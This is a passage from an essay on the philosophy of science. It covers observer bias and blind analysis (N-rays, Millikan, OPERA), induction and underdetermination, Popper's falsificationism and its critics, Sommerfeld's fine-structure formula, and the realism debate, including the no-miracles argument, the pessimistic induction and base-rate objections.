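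Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, published in 1913, is a simpler case. He assumed that electric charge comes in equal units and designed his experiment accordingly. But if the charges on his oil drops had not been multiples of a common unit, he would have found that his assumption was wrong. Kosso's condition is therefore a good safeguard, but a test can be fair without it, because fairness depends mostly on whether the assumptions leave room for the theory to fail.

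The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that philosophers of science now tend to accept that all empirical results are theory-laden. They regard this as necessary, since a number in a notebook has no bearing on a theory until someone connects the two. The entry adds that theory does harm when it settles in advance whether the results will support a hypothesis. Philosophers once hoped to keep theory out of observation altogether, but many now study how scientists find and correct misleading assumptions.

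### N-rays and blind analysis

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. X-rays and radioactivity were recent discoveries, so another kind of ray seemed plausible. To detect N-rays, an observer watched a small spark or a faintly glowing screen in a dark room and judged whether it became slightly brighter. Brewer and Lambert report that about 100 scientists soon published more than 300 papers on the rays. Others looked for the brightening but did not see it.

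The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum and read out the positions where he detected them. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings continued as before. He also asked the observers to say when he was blocking the rays with his hand, but they could not. He published his account in *Nature*, and most physicists outside France lost interest.

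In the 1920s James Chadwick used a similar test to settle a dispute between laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna. Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna counted faint flashes on a screen, which they took as a sign that certain elements were breaking up. Ernest Rutherford's team in Cambridge couldn't find these flashes. Chadwick went to Vienna and, without telling the assistants, switched the apparatus between its normal state and one that kept all particles from reaching the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both states.

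Brewer and Lambert think a meter with a clear reading would have prevented the N-ray affair. A meter would have helped, but an observer's beliefs can still influence results recorded with instruments. Blondlot also had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with N-rays than without them. Wood noticed that an assistant moved the plate by hand between the two conditions, and suspected that one side had received slightly longer exposures.

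People can also influence a result by choosing which data to keep. In April 1912 Millikan wrote "Publish" next to his data for one oil drop. Then he calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He left out many other drops too, although he stated in print that he had included them all. The historian Allan Franklin later recalculated the charge with the missing drops and found that they made little difference, but Millikan's method of selection would also have hidden a real disagreement.

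Scientists can also select results in a subtler way, without being dishonest. A physicist who measures a constant and gets an unexpected value will probably look for mistakes and find some, but if she gets the accepted value, she is more likely to stop looking. Brewer and Lambert note that published values of physical constants tend to cluster for years, then jump, then cluster around the new value, a pattern physicists call "intellectual phase locking".

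Blind analysis is a defence against this. Scientists hide the result from themselves until they have made all their decisions about which data to keep and which corrections to apply. One method is to have a computer or a colleague add a secret number b to the result, so that the team sees only

displayed value = measured value + b

The team can still check whether two halves of the data agree, because the hidden offset b cancels when they subtract one half's result from the other's. But they can't tell whether a correction moves the result towards the value they expect. When the analysis is finished, they remove b and publish the result, whatever it is.

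In the 1930s Frank Dunnington used a similar method to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus, so he asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees without telling him the exact value. He measured it only after he had finished the rest of the analysis. In a recent experiment on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, two physicists from outside the team set the main clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the true rate secret until 2021.

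Blind analysis protects only against the influence of the expected answer, so it can't reveal a fault in the equipment. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which had analysed its data blind, reported that neutrinos travelling from Switzerland to Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Some months later the team found that the main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

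## Scientific models as well-reasoned guesses

A scientist with perfect instruments and no bias would still have data about only a small part of what a scientific model covers. A model is a description, often simplified, of some part of the world, from which people can work out what should happen. A model of Mars's orbit gives the planet's position at every moment, including when nobody was looking, and a model of the atom describes things too small to see.

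### Why the data never settle the model

In *The False Hopes of Traditional Epistemology* (2000), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls a rule of inference "ampliative" if it leads to conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Hume argued that nobody can justify such rules:

1. Any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones.
2. Pure reasoning can't establish this assumption, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change.
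3. Experience can't establish it either. The assumption has held in the past, but to conclude that it will hold in future is to make the same assumption again.
4. So nobody can justify the assumption without arguing in a circle.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction will succeed if any method can. In his simplest case, a forecaster sets the chance of rain tomorrow equal to the share of past days on which it rained. If that share settles towards some value, her forecasts will too, and Reichenbach thought that no method would work if it never settles. But van Fraassen points out that this forecaster would soon be giving nearly the same chance of rain in winter as in summer. She could count only past July days when forecasting for July, but then it is unclear whether a forecast for July 4 should count only past Independence Days. This problem of choosing a reference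 class also arose for the medical test.

A cleverer rule could correct itself as it went along, but any rule that a person or computer could follow will fail in some possible climate where another such rule would succeed. The proof uses an idea that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any such forecasting rule, there is a possible climate in which it rains on exactly those days when the rule puts the chance of rain below one half. The rule would do badly there every day, but someone who worked out its forecasts and predicted the opposite would always be right.

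Induction therefore has no general guarantee, which a fallibilist can accept.

Hume's problem is whether to extend a pattern beyond the data. Another problem is which pattern to extend, since different models can fit the same observations. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Often it is temporary, and another measurement rules out one of the models. But some rival models predict the same observations in every possible case. Newton believed in absolute space, and his laws work equally well whether the whole universe is at rest in that space or drifting through it at a steady 100 kilometres per second. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) contrasts such rivals, which arise naturally in physics, with ones that philosophers invent. Inventing one is easy. For example, one could claim that there are no electrons but that everything observable happens as if there were.

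### Guessing, from Xenophanes to Feynman

The idea that human beliefs about the world are guesses is about 2,500 years old. The Greek poet and philosopher Xenophanes wrote that nobody has known the certain truth about the gods or the world, and that a person who happened to state it would not know that they had. Karl Popper translated the end of the passage as saying that everything is "a woven web of guesses". Other translators use "opinion" or "seeming", so the word "guesses" partly reflects Popper's own philosophy. But Xenophanes also wrote that people find out what is better by searching over time, which suggests he thought some guesses improve on others.

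Charles Sanders Peirce gave this kind of guessing a logical form, which he called abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. For instance, someone who finds fossil fish far inland may suspect that the sea once covered the land. Peirce thought abduction only suggests a hypothesis, which scientists must then test. He considered this way of forming and testing hypotheses far more important to science than simple generalisation. But according to van Fraassen, Peirce couldn't show that when a hypothesis fails, the next one will be any closer to the truth.

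Popper put refutation at the centre of his account of science. No number of planets moving in ellipses can prove that all planets do, but one planet that doesn't would refute the law. He concluded that scientists should propose bold conjectures, try hard to refute them, and keep each one only until it is refuted.

The physicist Richard Feynman described a similar method in *Seeking New Laws* (1964), a lecture at Cornell University. To find a new law, he said, physicists first guess it, then compute what would follow if it were right, and then compare the result with experiment. If the two disagree, the guess is wrong, however clever or famous the person who made it. He added that physicists first have to check the experiment and the calculation. He recalled that when physicists were looking for the law behind radioactive beta decay, the right guess disagreed with several experiments that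 turned out to be wrong.

Feynman's method works only for precise guesses. In his example, someone explains a man's hatred of his mother by saying that she didn't love him enough when he was a child. If it turns out that she loved him a great deal, they can say instead that she was overindulgent. Unless they say beforehand how much love is too little and how much is too much, no childhood could count against the theory.

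He also denied that guessing is easy. Strangers often wrote to tell him that space might not be continuous, or that some part of quantum mechanics might be wrong. He said physicists already knew that but lacked an exact replacement. He compared the letter writers to someone who walks up to a person trying to open a safe and suggests 10-20-30. The person at the safe may have already tried that combination or know that the middle number is 32.

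### Whether tested guesses deserve trust

Calling theories guesses is a useful reminder that they could be wrong, but the word usually also implies little evidence. If we use it both for a fairgoer's estimate of how many sweets are in a jar and for a chemist's view that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, we can't tell from it how much to trust either of them, and anyone with an untested idea can say that it is one guess against another.

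Someone once asked Feynman whether he could prove that flying saucers were impossible. He said he couldn't, but that they were very unlikely. When told that this was unscientific, he replied that scientists can only say what is "more likely and less likely".

Popper could not give this answer, because he denied that evidence makes a theory more probable. He agreed with Hume that induction is "in no sense justified". He also held that a universal law has a probability of zero, since it covers infinitely many cases, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. He called a theory that passed severe tests "corroborated", but meant this only as a report on its past performance.

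David Stove objected in a 1982 book that Popper's view leaves no reason to rely on tested theories. If, as Popper wrote, there are "no such things as good positive reasons", an engineer has no more reason to expect a bridge to stand if its design uses a well-tested theory of steel than if it uses an untested one. Stove also accused Popper of using words such as "knowledge" and "discovery" without their usual implication of success. He compared this to a journalist writing that a minister "refuted" an allegation when the minister only denied it.

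Stove thought the mistake came from assuming that only a deductive proof gives any reason to believe a conclusion. If you hold 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery, you have an excellent reason to expect to win. Someone who reminds you that you could still lose has told you nothing new, so you have no reason to become less confident.

Popper and his defenders have several replies. Popper said that the engineer has to act on some theory, and that nothing could be more rational than choosing the one that has best survived criticism. Alan Musgrave holds that surviving serious criticism is a reason to believe a theory but not a reason to think it probable. David Miller argues that rational people don't need reasons for their beliefs, and only have to give up the ones that fail under criticism.

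These replies work well when the rival theory has failed a test, but less well when it has passed all the same tests. An example is the theory that steel behaves normally until next Tuesday and then becomes as soft as butter, which is consistent with every test so far. A Popperian can call this theory arbitrary, or a bad explanation, because it gives no reason for the change. But that helps the engineer only if arbitrary theories are less likely to be true, and claiming that they are means offering the kind of positive reason that Popper rejected. Musgrave's distinction doesn't help much either, because someone deciding whether to cross the bridge on Wednesday wants to know how likely it is to hold.

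It therefore seems better to keep what Popper said about inventing and testing theories, and to drop his claim that passing a test gives no reason to believe a theory. His argument from probability is not a serious obstacle, because we don't have to give every law a probability of exactly zero. If a law starts with even a one in a million chance of being true, good evidence can make it very probable.

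### What makes a guess well reasoned

A successful prediction supports a theory much more when it is risky, meaning that it would probably have failed if the theory were false. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the French Academy of Sciences with a theory that light consists of waves in an elastic medium. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the centre of the shadow of a small round disc should be as bright as if the disc weren't there. According to Worrall's *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, most of Fresnel's colleagues thought this consequence was absurd and disproved the theory. François Arago did the experiment and found the bright spot.

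Bayes' rule explains why seeing the spot impressed people. If the spot was certain to appear under Fresnel's theory and had a one in a hundred chance of appearing otherwise, seeing it multiplied the odds that the theory was right by 100. The odds would barely have changed if everyone had expected the spot anyway.

Even when a risky prediction succeeds, the theory behind it can be false. In 1811 the anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel predicted that human embryos would have gill slits, because he thought that humans, as the most perfect animals, pass through the forms of less perfect ones as they develop. *The misleading evidence that fooled scientists for decades* (Vickers, 2018) describes how researchers found slits resembling gills in 1827. The modern explanation is that humans and fish have a common ancestor. Meckel's supporters could not have given that explanation its proper weight, because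 Darwin had not yet published it. When people judge how improbable a result would be if a theory were false, they can consider only the alternatives they have thought of. Vickers thinks such cases are rare and that radically false theories usually make false predictions.

Agreement between independent methods is also evidence for a model. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell used electrical and magnetic measurements to calculate how fast waves should travel through an electromagnetic field, and the result matched the speed of light. He concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave, because it would be a great coincidence if two separate media filled all of space and carried waves at the same speed.

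In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin argued for the existence of atoms by comparing more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas. The estimates were based on phenomena as different as Brownian motion, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. They all fell between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. It is hard to see why they should have agreed if molecules did not exist. The argument would be much weaker if all the methods had relied on the same doubtful assumption.

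A third sign is a good fit with few adjustable parameters, the numbers in a model that scientists choose to match the data. Suppose that someone hangs one, two, three and then four equal weights from a spring, and measures how far it stretches to within about 0.2 cm. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its starting height. The line that fits these measurements best is:

stretch = 0.15 + 1.94x

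where x is the number of weights. A cubic curve has four parameters and passes through every point exactly:

stretch = 2 − 1.15x + 1.45x² − 0.2x³

| Weights | Measured stretch (cm) | Line (cm) | Cubic (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.09 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.03 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 5.97 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 7.91 | 7.8 |
| 5 | not yet measured | 9.85 | 7.5 |
| 6 | not yet measured | 11.79 | 4.1 |

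The cubic fits better than the straight line but predicts that a fifth weight will make the spring shorter. Its perfect fit is no evidence for it, because some cubic passes through any four such points, whatever the spring does. The curve follows the measurement errors. Most sets of four points lie nowhere near a straight line, so the line could easily have failed to fit.

The example also illustrates underdetermination. If we add 0.1(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to the cubic, the new curve still passes through all four points, because the extra term is zero at each of them. But it predicts 9.9 cm for five weights instead of 7.5 cm. By changing the 0.1, we could get any prediction we liked.

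Kepler's ellipses had the same advantage as the straight line, with many more data points. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom Worrall quotes, observed that Tycho's recorded positions for a planet all lay on one ellipse. Kepler never supposed that the planet's real path was different and that Tycho had happened to look only when it crossed the ellipse. A few numbers specify an ellipse, so it could have failed to fit many of those positions.

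Simplicity is still only a guide. Enough weight will permanently stretch the spring or break it, and the straight line will no longer predict its length.

### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

A theory can do well by all these standards and still be wrong about what exists. Glowing hydrogen gives out light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as bright lines in a spectrum. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the main lines by supposing that the electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits and emits light when it jumps from one to another. A good enough spectroscope shows that each line is really two or more lines close together, a "fine structure" that Bohr's model didn't explain.

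In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld improved the model by letting the orbits be ellipses and by including an effect of relativity, that an electron's mass increases with its speed. He derived this formula for the permitted energies:

E = mc² × [1 + α²Z² / (r + √(k² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2)

Here m is the mass of an electron at rest, c is the speed of light and Z is the number of protons in the nucleus (1 for hydrogen). The constant α, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electric force, and r and k are whole numbers that identify the orbit. Sommerfeld had little room to adjust the formula to fit the spectral lines, because physicists already had values for m, c and α from other experiments. For hydrogen's second energy level, the formula gives two energies that differ by about 1/75,000 of the energy that binds the electron.

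Measurements supported Sommerfeld's formula, and physicists still use it. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) describes it as the accepted expression for the energy levels of one-electron atoms, although later physicists have added tiny corrections. In 1928 Paul Dirac published an equation that combines quantum mechanics with special relativity, and when physicists solved it for hydrogen, they got exactly the same formula.

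But Sommerfeld assumed that electrons follow orbits, which they don't in modern quantum mechanics. He also knew nothing of spin, which physicists usually give as the cause of the fine structure. Erwin Schrödinger's attempt at a relativistic wave equation was in many ways closer to modern theory, yet it made the split in the second energy level too large by a factor of 8/3. *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) reports that Werner Heisenberg called the agreement between Sommerfeld's and Dirac's results a miracle, and that Schrödinger thought it was an accident of calculation.

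Many physicists have explained Sommerfeld's success by saying that he left out both the wave nature of electrons and their spin, and that these two mistakes happened to cancel. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, disagrees, building on work by the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn. When Dirac made quantum mechanics relativistic, spin followed from his equation without a separate assumption. In Sommerfeld's theory, relativity makes the electron's elliptical orbit slowly rotate, and Biedenharn showed that this rotation plays the same mathematical part in Sommerfeld's calculation as spin does in Dirac's. On this account, Sommerfeld got the structure right but was wrong about what had that structure.

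Vickers concludes that Sommerfeld's success should have raised people's confidence in every part of the theory, most of all in the mathematical structure, which the derivation required, and much less in the orbits, since other physical pictures lead to the same energies. An eclipse prediction is different, because even a small error in the Sun's position would make it wrong.

The theory's parts are easier to separate now than they were then. Physicists knew the theory had problems, since they needed extra rules to specify which jumps occur, and none of the rules they tried between 1916 and 1926 worked perfectly. Even so, according to the historian Helge Kragh, whom Vickers cites, most physicists believed that Sommerfeld's explanation was completely true. Vickers answers that he is describing what the evidence warranted, not what people believed. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't much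 help scientists who have only one explanation and can't yet imagine another.

Pizzochero describes a case in which errors clearly did cancel. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, and the ratio of the two conductivities is nearly the same for all metals at a given temperature. In 1900 Paul Drude explained this by treating the electrons in a metal as an ordinary gas, and came close to the measured ratio. Quantum theory later showed that he had made the electrons' capacity to hold heat roughly a hundred times too large and the square of their speed roughly a hundred times too small. The errors cancelled because the ratio depends on the product of these two quantities. Correcting only one error would have made his answer wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

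### How a false model can be accurate

Most useful false models are accurate because their errors are too small to matter for the purpose at hand, not because of such luck. In *The Relativity of Wrong*, the science writer Isaac Asimov (1989) used the shape of the Earth to explain this to an English literature student who had written to him that scientists in every century think they understand the universe and are always wrong.

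Asimov compared how far the Earth's surface curves away from a flat plane over one mile under different models of its shape. The drop is zero for a flat Earth and about 0.000126 miles, or 8 inches, for a sphere of the Earth's size. The Earth is slightly flattened at the poles, and for this shape he gave a range of 7.973 to 8.027 inches. (Modern measurements give about 7.97 to 8.05.) By his figures, replacing the sphere with the flattened sphere changes the drop by at most 0.027 inches, about 300 times less than the change from plane to sphere. In 1958, satellite data showed that the southern half of the Earth bulges slightly more than the northern half, which changed the drop per mile by only millionths of an inch.

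The Earth is neither flat nor a perfect sphere, but thinking it is a perfect sphere is much less wrong. How much an error matters also depends on the use. Treating the ground as flat works for a builder but not for a navigator crossing an ocean, because the Earth's surface curves away from a level line by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. The drop is 8 inches after one mile, about 67 feet after ten, and well over a mile after a hundred.

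Newton's mechanics is accurate in the same way. In Newton's theory, the momentum of an object with mass m and speed v is mv. In special relativity, it is mv multiplied by:

1/√(1 − v²/c²) ≈ 1 + v²/2c²

The approximation is good when v is much smaller than the speed of light, c. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and light travels at about 300,000. So v/c is about 10⁻⁴, and Newton's formula is too low by a fraction of about v²/2c², or five parts in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the correct momentum is about 2.3 times Newton's value, so his formula is too inaccurate to use.

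As v/c approaches zero, relativity's equations turn into Newton's, so physicists call Newton's mechanics a limiting case of relativity. Worrall notes that scientists generally require a new theory to give nearly the same results as the old one wherever the old one worked.

Asimov concluded that theories are "not so much wrong as incomplete". This is true of their predictions, but their accounts of what exists can change much more. Feynman pointed out that physicists had to replace Newton's whole conception of space and time to correct a tiny error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. In Asimov's own example, a spherical surface departs from a flat one by only 8 inches in the first mile, but a flat Earth must either have an edge or go on forever, while a spherical Earth is finite and has no edge.

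### What to believe about a successful model

Even if very accurate theories can be wrong about what exists, scientific realists think we should believe that a successful theory is approximately true, mainly because its success would otherwise be an incredible coincidence. Lipton compares a theory, as realists see it, to a map, which may contain mistakes but still shows how things are.

The main objection is that successful theories have often been badly wrong about unobservable things, as Sommerfeld was about orbits. Many realists answer that we should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its success. But people at the time may not be able to tell which parts those are. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that nineteenth-century physicists would have found it unintelligible to accept that light is a wave while denying that it travels through a medium. "Approximately" is also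 hard to define for claims about what exists. Drude's ratio was a little too low, but electrons don't approximately have orbits in any obvious sense.

In 1989, John Worrall proposed a more cautious view, which he called structural realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted to account for both the success of theories and their replacement. His main example was Fresnel's theory of light. Maxwell's theory replaced Fresnel's elastic medium with an electromagnetic field but kept Fresnel's exact equations for how much light a surface reflects at each angle. Worrall wrote that the continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content". He thinks we should believe that a successful theory is right, or nearly right, about how unobservable things are related, but should not expect it to be right about what they are.

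The mathematician Max Newman raised the best-known objection to this kind of view in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Suppose all we know about four things is that some relation arranges them in a line. That is true of any four things, since we can list them in any order and let the relation be "comes earlier on the list". So if we know only the structure of the unobservable world, we seem to know little more than how many things it contains.

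Structural realists can answer that their theories must also make correct predictions, which not every arrangement would do. But then it isn't clear how much they believe beyond the predictions. They could also insist that only real physical relations count, not ones someone has made up by writing a list. This is more promising, but it requires them to know something about which relations are physical, which is more than knowing structure. Stemeroff (2022) makes the related argument that an equation's survival supports realism only if the old and new theories both use it to represent the same reality. Otherwise scientists may have kept it only because it was useful.

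Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, introduced in 1980, requires still less belief. According to his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, and a scientist who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. Van Fraassen agrees with realists that a theory of electrons really is about electrons and is either true or false, but he thinks scientists can do their work without deciding which. It is also safer to believe that a theory is empirically adequate than to believe that it is true, because a false theory can still be empirically adequate, whereas a true one must be.

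One objection is that constructive empiricists also go far beyond their data. To believe that Kepler's ellipse is empirically adequate, they have to believe that Mars stayed on it even when nobody was watching. Worrall argues that they can justify this only by saying it would be an incredible coincidence if every recorded position fell on the ellipse and the unrecorded ones didn't. Realists use the same kind of reasoning to argue for electrons. Van Fraassen can reply that people need beliefs about unobserved but observable events to plan their lives, and don't need beliefs about electrons. But even if beliefs about observable events are more useful, that doesn't show that the evidence for electrons is any weaker.

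He also has to explain why the limits of human eyesight should matter so much. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because a person who travelled there could see them without a telescope, but he doesn't count things people can detect only with a microscope. If human eyes were a little sharper and could see bacteria unaided, then by his standard scientists who accepted the germ theory of disease would have to believe in bacteria, even though the evidence from microscopes would be the same as it is now.

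## What the fate of past theories says about present ones

Whether to believe in things like electrons depends partly on how often successful theories have been wrong about what exists. Two well-known arguments address this for science as a whole: the no-miracles argument, based on how well current theories work, and the pessimistic induction, based on earlier theories that also worked but turned out to be false.

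### The no-miracles argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that only a miracle could explain the success of science if realism were wrong. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. Realists think it would take a miracle for a theory to be that accurate without being at least approximately true.

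Let S mean that a theory makes successful predictions, T that it is approximately true, and ¬T that it is not. The argument is then:

1. A true theory would very probably succeed, so P(S | T) is high.
2. A false theory would very probably fail, so P(S | ¬T) is low.
3. Therefore a successful theory is very probably true, so P(T | S) is high.

Magnus and Callender illustrate this by setting P(S | T) at 0.95, P(S | ¬T) at 0.05, and the theory's overall chance of succeeding at 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the theory is then true with probability 0.997 if it succeeds. But these figures imply that the theory already had about a 0.94 chance of being true, so most of the confidence was there before anyone tested it. If the prior probability had been one in a thousand, the same success would have raised it only to about 2%, as with the patient who tests positive for a rare disease.

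### Laudan's pessimistic induction

In 1981 the American philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that scientists once found successful and later abandoned, including the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory of heat, and the medieval astronomers' theory that crystalline spheres carried the planets. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory that we still think describes real things, one could find "half a dozen" successful ones that we now think do not.

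If six out of seven successful theories were false, then P(T | S) was only 1/7, or about 14%. The conclusion of the pessimistic induction, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, is that today's theories will also end up in courses on the history of science sooner or later. Successful false theories also count against the second step of the no-miracles argument, because each one is a reason to think that P(S | ¬T) is higher than realists suppose.

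Laudan's ratio was only an impression, but his argument doesn't depend on a figure that high. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, distinguishes a strong version, which predicts that most current theories will be abandoned, from a weak one, which predicts only that a significant share will. Even the weak version is a problem for realists if nobody can tell which theories those are.

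The share of all theories that have failed can also mislead. Suppose, as an extreme case, that science has 100 fields, each with one current theory. In 80 fields the theory has never changed, and in each of the other 20 it has changed 30 times. That makes 600 discarded theories and 100 current ones, so 6/7 of all theories have failed, yet 80% of current theories belong to fields with no failures. In 2002, Marc Lange called the mistake of overlooking this the turnover fallacy.

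It therefore seems better to apply the induction to one field at a time. Fahrbach's example is a review of highly cited clinical studies reporting that a treatment worked. Later studies of similar or better quality contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects in another 16%. That is a good reason to be cautious about the next such study but has little bearing on the periodic table.

### Unconceived alternatives

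Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* focuses on the people who invent theories rather than the theories themselves. Scientists often argue by elimination, comparing the explanations they have thought of and accepting the one that fits the evidence best. This leads to the truth only if the true explanation is among those they considered. Stanford argues that it often wasn't, because scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theory their successors came to accept, even though the evidence they already had supported it just as well.

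Stanford's main examples come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same hereditary material, without any contribution from the parent's body. August Weismann defended a theory of that kind in the 1880s. But Weismann thought that as an embryo grows, its cells divide the hereditary material among them, so that a muscle cell keeps only what it needs to be muscle. He missed the possibility that nearly every cell keeps a full set and uses different parts of it.

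Stanford's version answers a common objection to Laudan, that current theories have passed much better tests than phlogiston did. Better tests rule out more of the explanations scientists have considered, without supplying any they haven't thought of. Realists can reply that many more people are now looking for alternatives. Stanford has argued that professional training, peer review and competition for grants make scientists more conservative, which could cancel some of this advantage, but nobody has measured either effect.

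The historical evidence is also open to interpretation. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, mentions an earlier paper of his arguing that both realists and their opponents can read Stanford's cases in their favour. Weismann, for instance, was wrong about how cells divide the hereditary material but right that it passes down the generations largely unaffected by what happens to the body. Stanford's argument is strongest where scientists accept a theory mainly because they can think of nothing better, and weaker where they can observe what the theory describes by several independent methods, as they now can with chromosomes.

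### Mizrahi's random sample

Laudan chose his examples to make a point, so they can't show what share of theories failed. Mizrahi tried to get a random sample instead. He searched Oxford's dictionaries of chemistry and physics and its companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". From the 1,046 entries he found, he drew 40 theoretical posits, meaning things or processes that a theory says exist. He judged that scientists still accepted 32 of them, including electrons, enzymes and isotopes, had abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis), and were still debating five, including superstrings and the multiverse.

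Some of these judgements are doubtful. He lists jumping genes as debated, although biologists have long accepted them. He lists epigenesis as abandoned, but embryologists now accept its basic claim that an embryo's organs form gradually rather than being there from the start. Correcting both would help his case. On the other hand, he counts "ion", "ion pair", "ion atmosphere", "radical ion" and "counterions" as five separate successes, though they would probably all be kept or abandoned together.

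A more serious problem is that editors of a current dictionary choose entries that are useful to current readers, so they include nearly every posit scientists still accept but only the most famous of those that have been abandoned. Suppose Laudan was right and science had produced 600 posits that failed and 100 that lasted. If a dictionary listed all 100 survivors and one in 50 of the failures, it would have 100 accepted posits and 12 abandoned ones, and about 89% of a random sample would be accepted. Mizrahi correctly notes that his sources have entries on discarded theories such as phlogiston, but that doesn't show that they include discarded theories in the right proportion.

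His other samples have the same defect more severely, because they come from journal articles published since 1982. He also points out that phlogiston and caloric each lasted less than a century, while oxygen and molecules have lasted more than two. But age is a poor guide by itself, because astronomers believed in celestial spheres for almost 2,000 years.

A fairer test would draw a sample of posits from a reference work printed in, say, 1900, and count how many of them scientists still accept. Fahrbach's *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence* reports a similar, smaller test by the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, who compared seven astronomy textbooks from four decades and found that they largely agreed about the thermal history of the universe. Four decades is a short time, but the older books were not selected by people who knew what would survive.

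### The first 5% of science

Fahrbach's own argument concerns when Laudan's theories failed. He uses the number of journal articles as a rough measure of scientific work. Over the past 300 years, that number has doubled every 15 to 22 years. If it doubles every d years, the share of all work up to year Y that scientists had already done by an earlier year X is:

share = 1 / 2^((Y − X)/d)

If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, then by 1915 scientists had done only about 4% of the work they would complete by 2010. Estimates of the number of articles are similar, at about 3 million by 1915 out of 60 to 80 million by 2010. Fahrbach observes that scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list by 1915, so all of those failures fall within the first 5% of scientific work. He thinks a fair sample would give most weight to the last 50 to 80 years, in which he finds almost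 no failures among the best theories, such as evolution, the germ theory of disease and the conservation of mass-energy.

More research doesn't always mean better tests of a theory. Fahrbach admits that scientists rarely set out to retest a theory they have accepted, but they use it constantly, and each use can reveal a mistake. He also admits that in some fields, including much of psychology, new data are spread over many small theories, none of which gains much support. His claim therefore covers only theories that benefited from the growth in evidence.

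Brad Wray replied in 2013 that realists of earlier generations could have used the same argument. The formula supports him, because the share depends only on the number of years between the two dates. A realist in 1900 could have said that scientists had done about 96% of all scientific work since 1805, so the failures of the eighteenth century hardly counted. Within 30 years, relativity and quantum theory had replaced much of the physics of 1900. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Wray (2018) describes Fahrbach's position as a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege, meaning that Fahrbach treats our own time as special without showing that it is.

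Fahrbach has three answers. Realists in 1900 would have been defending theories with much less evidence behind them. They also could not have pointed to a period in which the best theories of every field had survived together, since the failed theories Laudan lists are spread fairly evenly over the time before 1900. Finally, their argument would have failed only because theories fell after 1900. Inferring that the same argument fails today assumes that theories will fall after today too, which is what Wray's side is trying to prove.

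The last answer is good but limited. Wray's comparison doesn't show that current theories will fail, but it does show that rapid growth alone doesn't protect them. Fahrbach's argument therefore depends on his claim that every refuted theory was only moderately successful, which he says he reached from general considerations, without examining the older theories one by one. Newton's mechanics is hard to call only moderately successful, since astronomers used it in 1846 to find Neptune within about a degree of the predicted place. Fahrbach could say that Newton's theory was approximately true and so was never refuted in the relevant sense. But he also excludes today's fundamental physics from his claim, partly because quantum theory and relativity seem to contradict each other. His argument is much more convincing for cells, germs and the periodic table than for the theories physicists consider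 most basic.

### Base rates nobody can count

Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the no-miracles argument commits the base rate fallacy. Even if false theories rarely succeed, a successful theory is probably true only if enough of the theories under test are true to begin with. *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (Howson 2013) defends this objection against later attempts to save the argument.

Peter Lewis made the corresponding point about the pessimistic induction in 2001. Suppose past scientists proposed 1,210 theories, of which only 10 were true. If all the true theories and 5% of the false ones succeeded, there were 10 successful true theories and 60 successful false ones. That matches Laudan's ratio of six to one, even though success raised the odds that a theory was true twentyfold. If scientists have since become better at proposing theories, so that one in five is true, then 83%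 of those that succeed today are true. Most theories that succeed now could therefore be true even if Laudan's ratio is correct.

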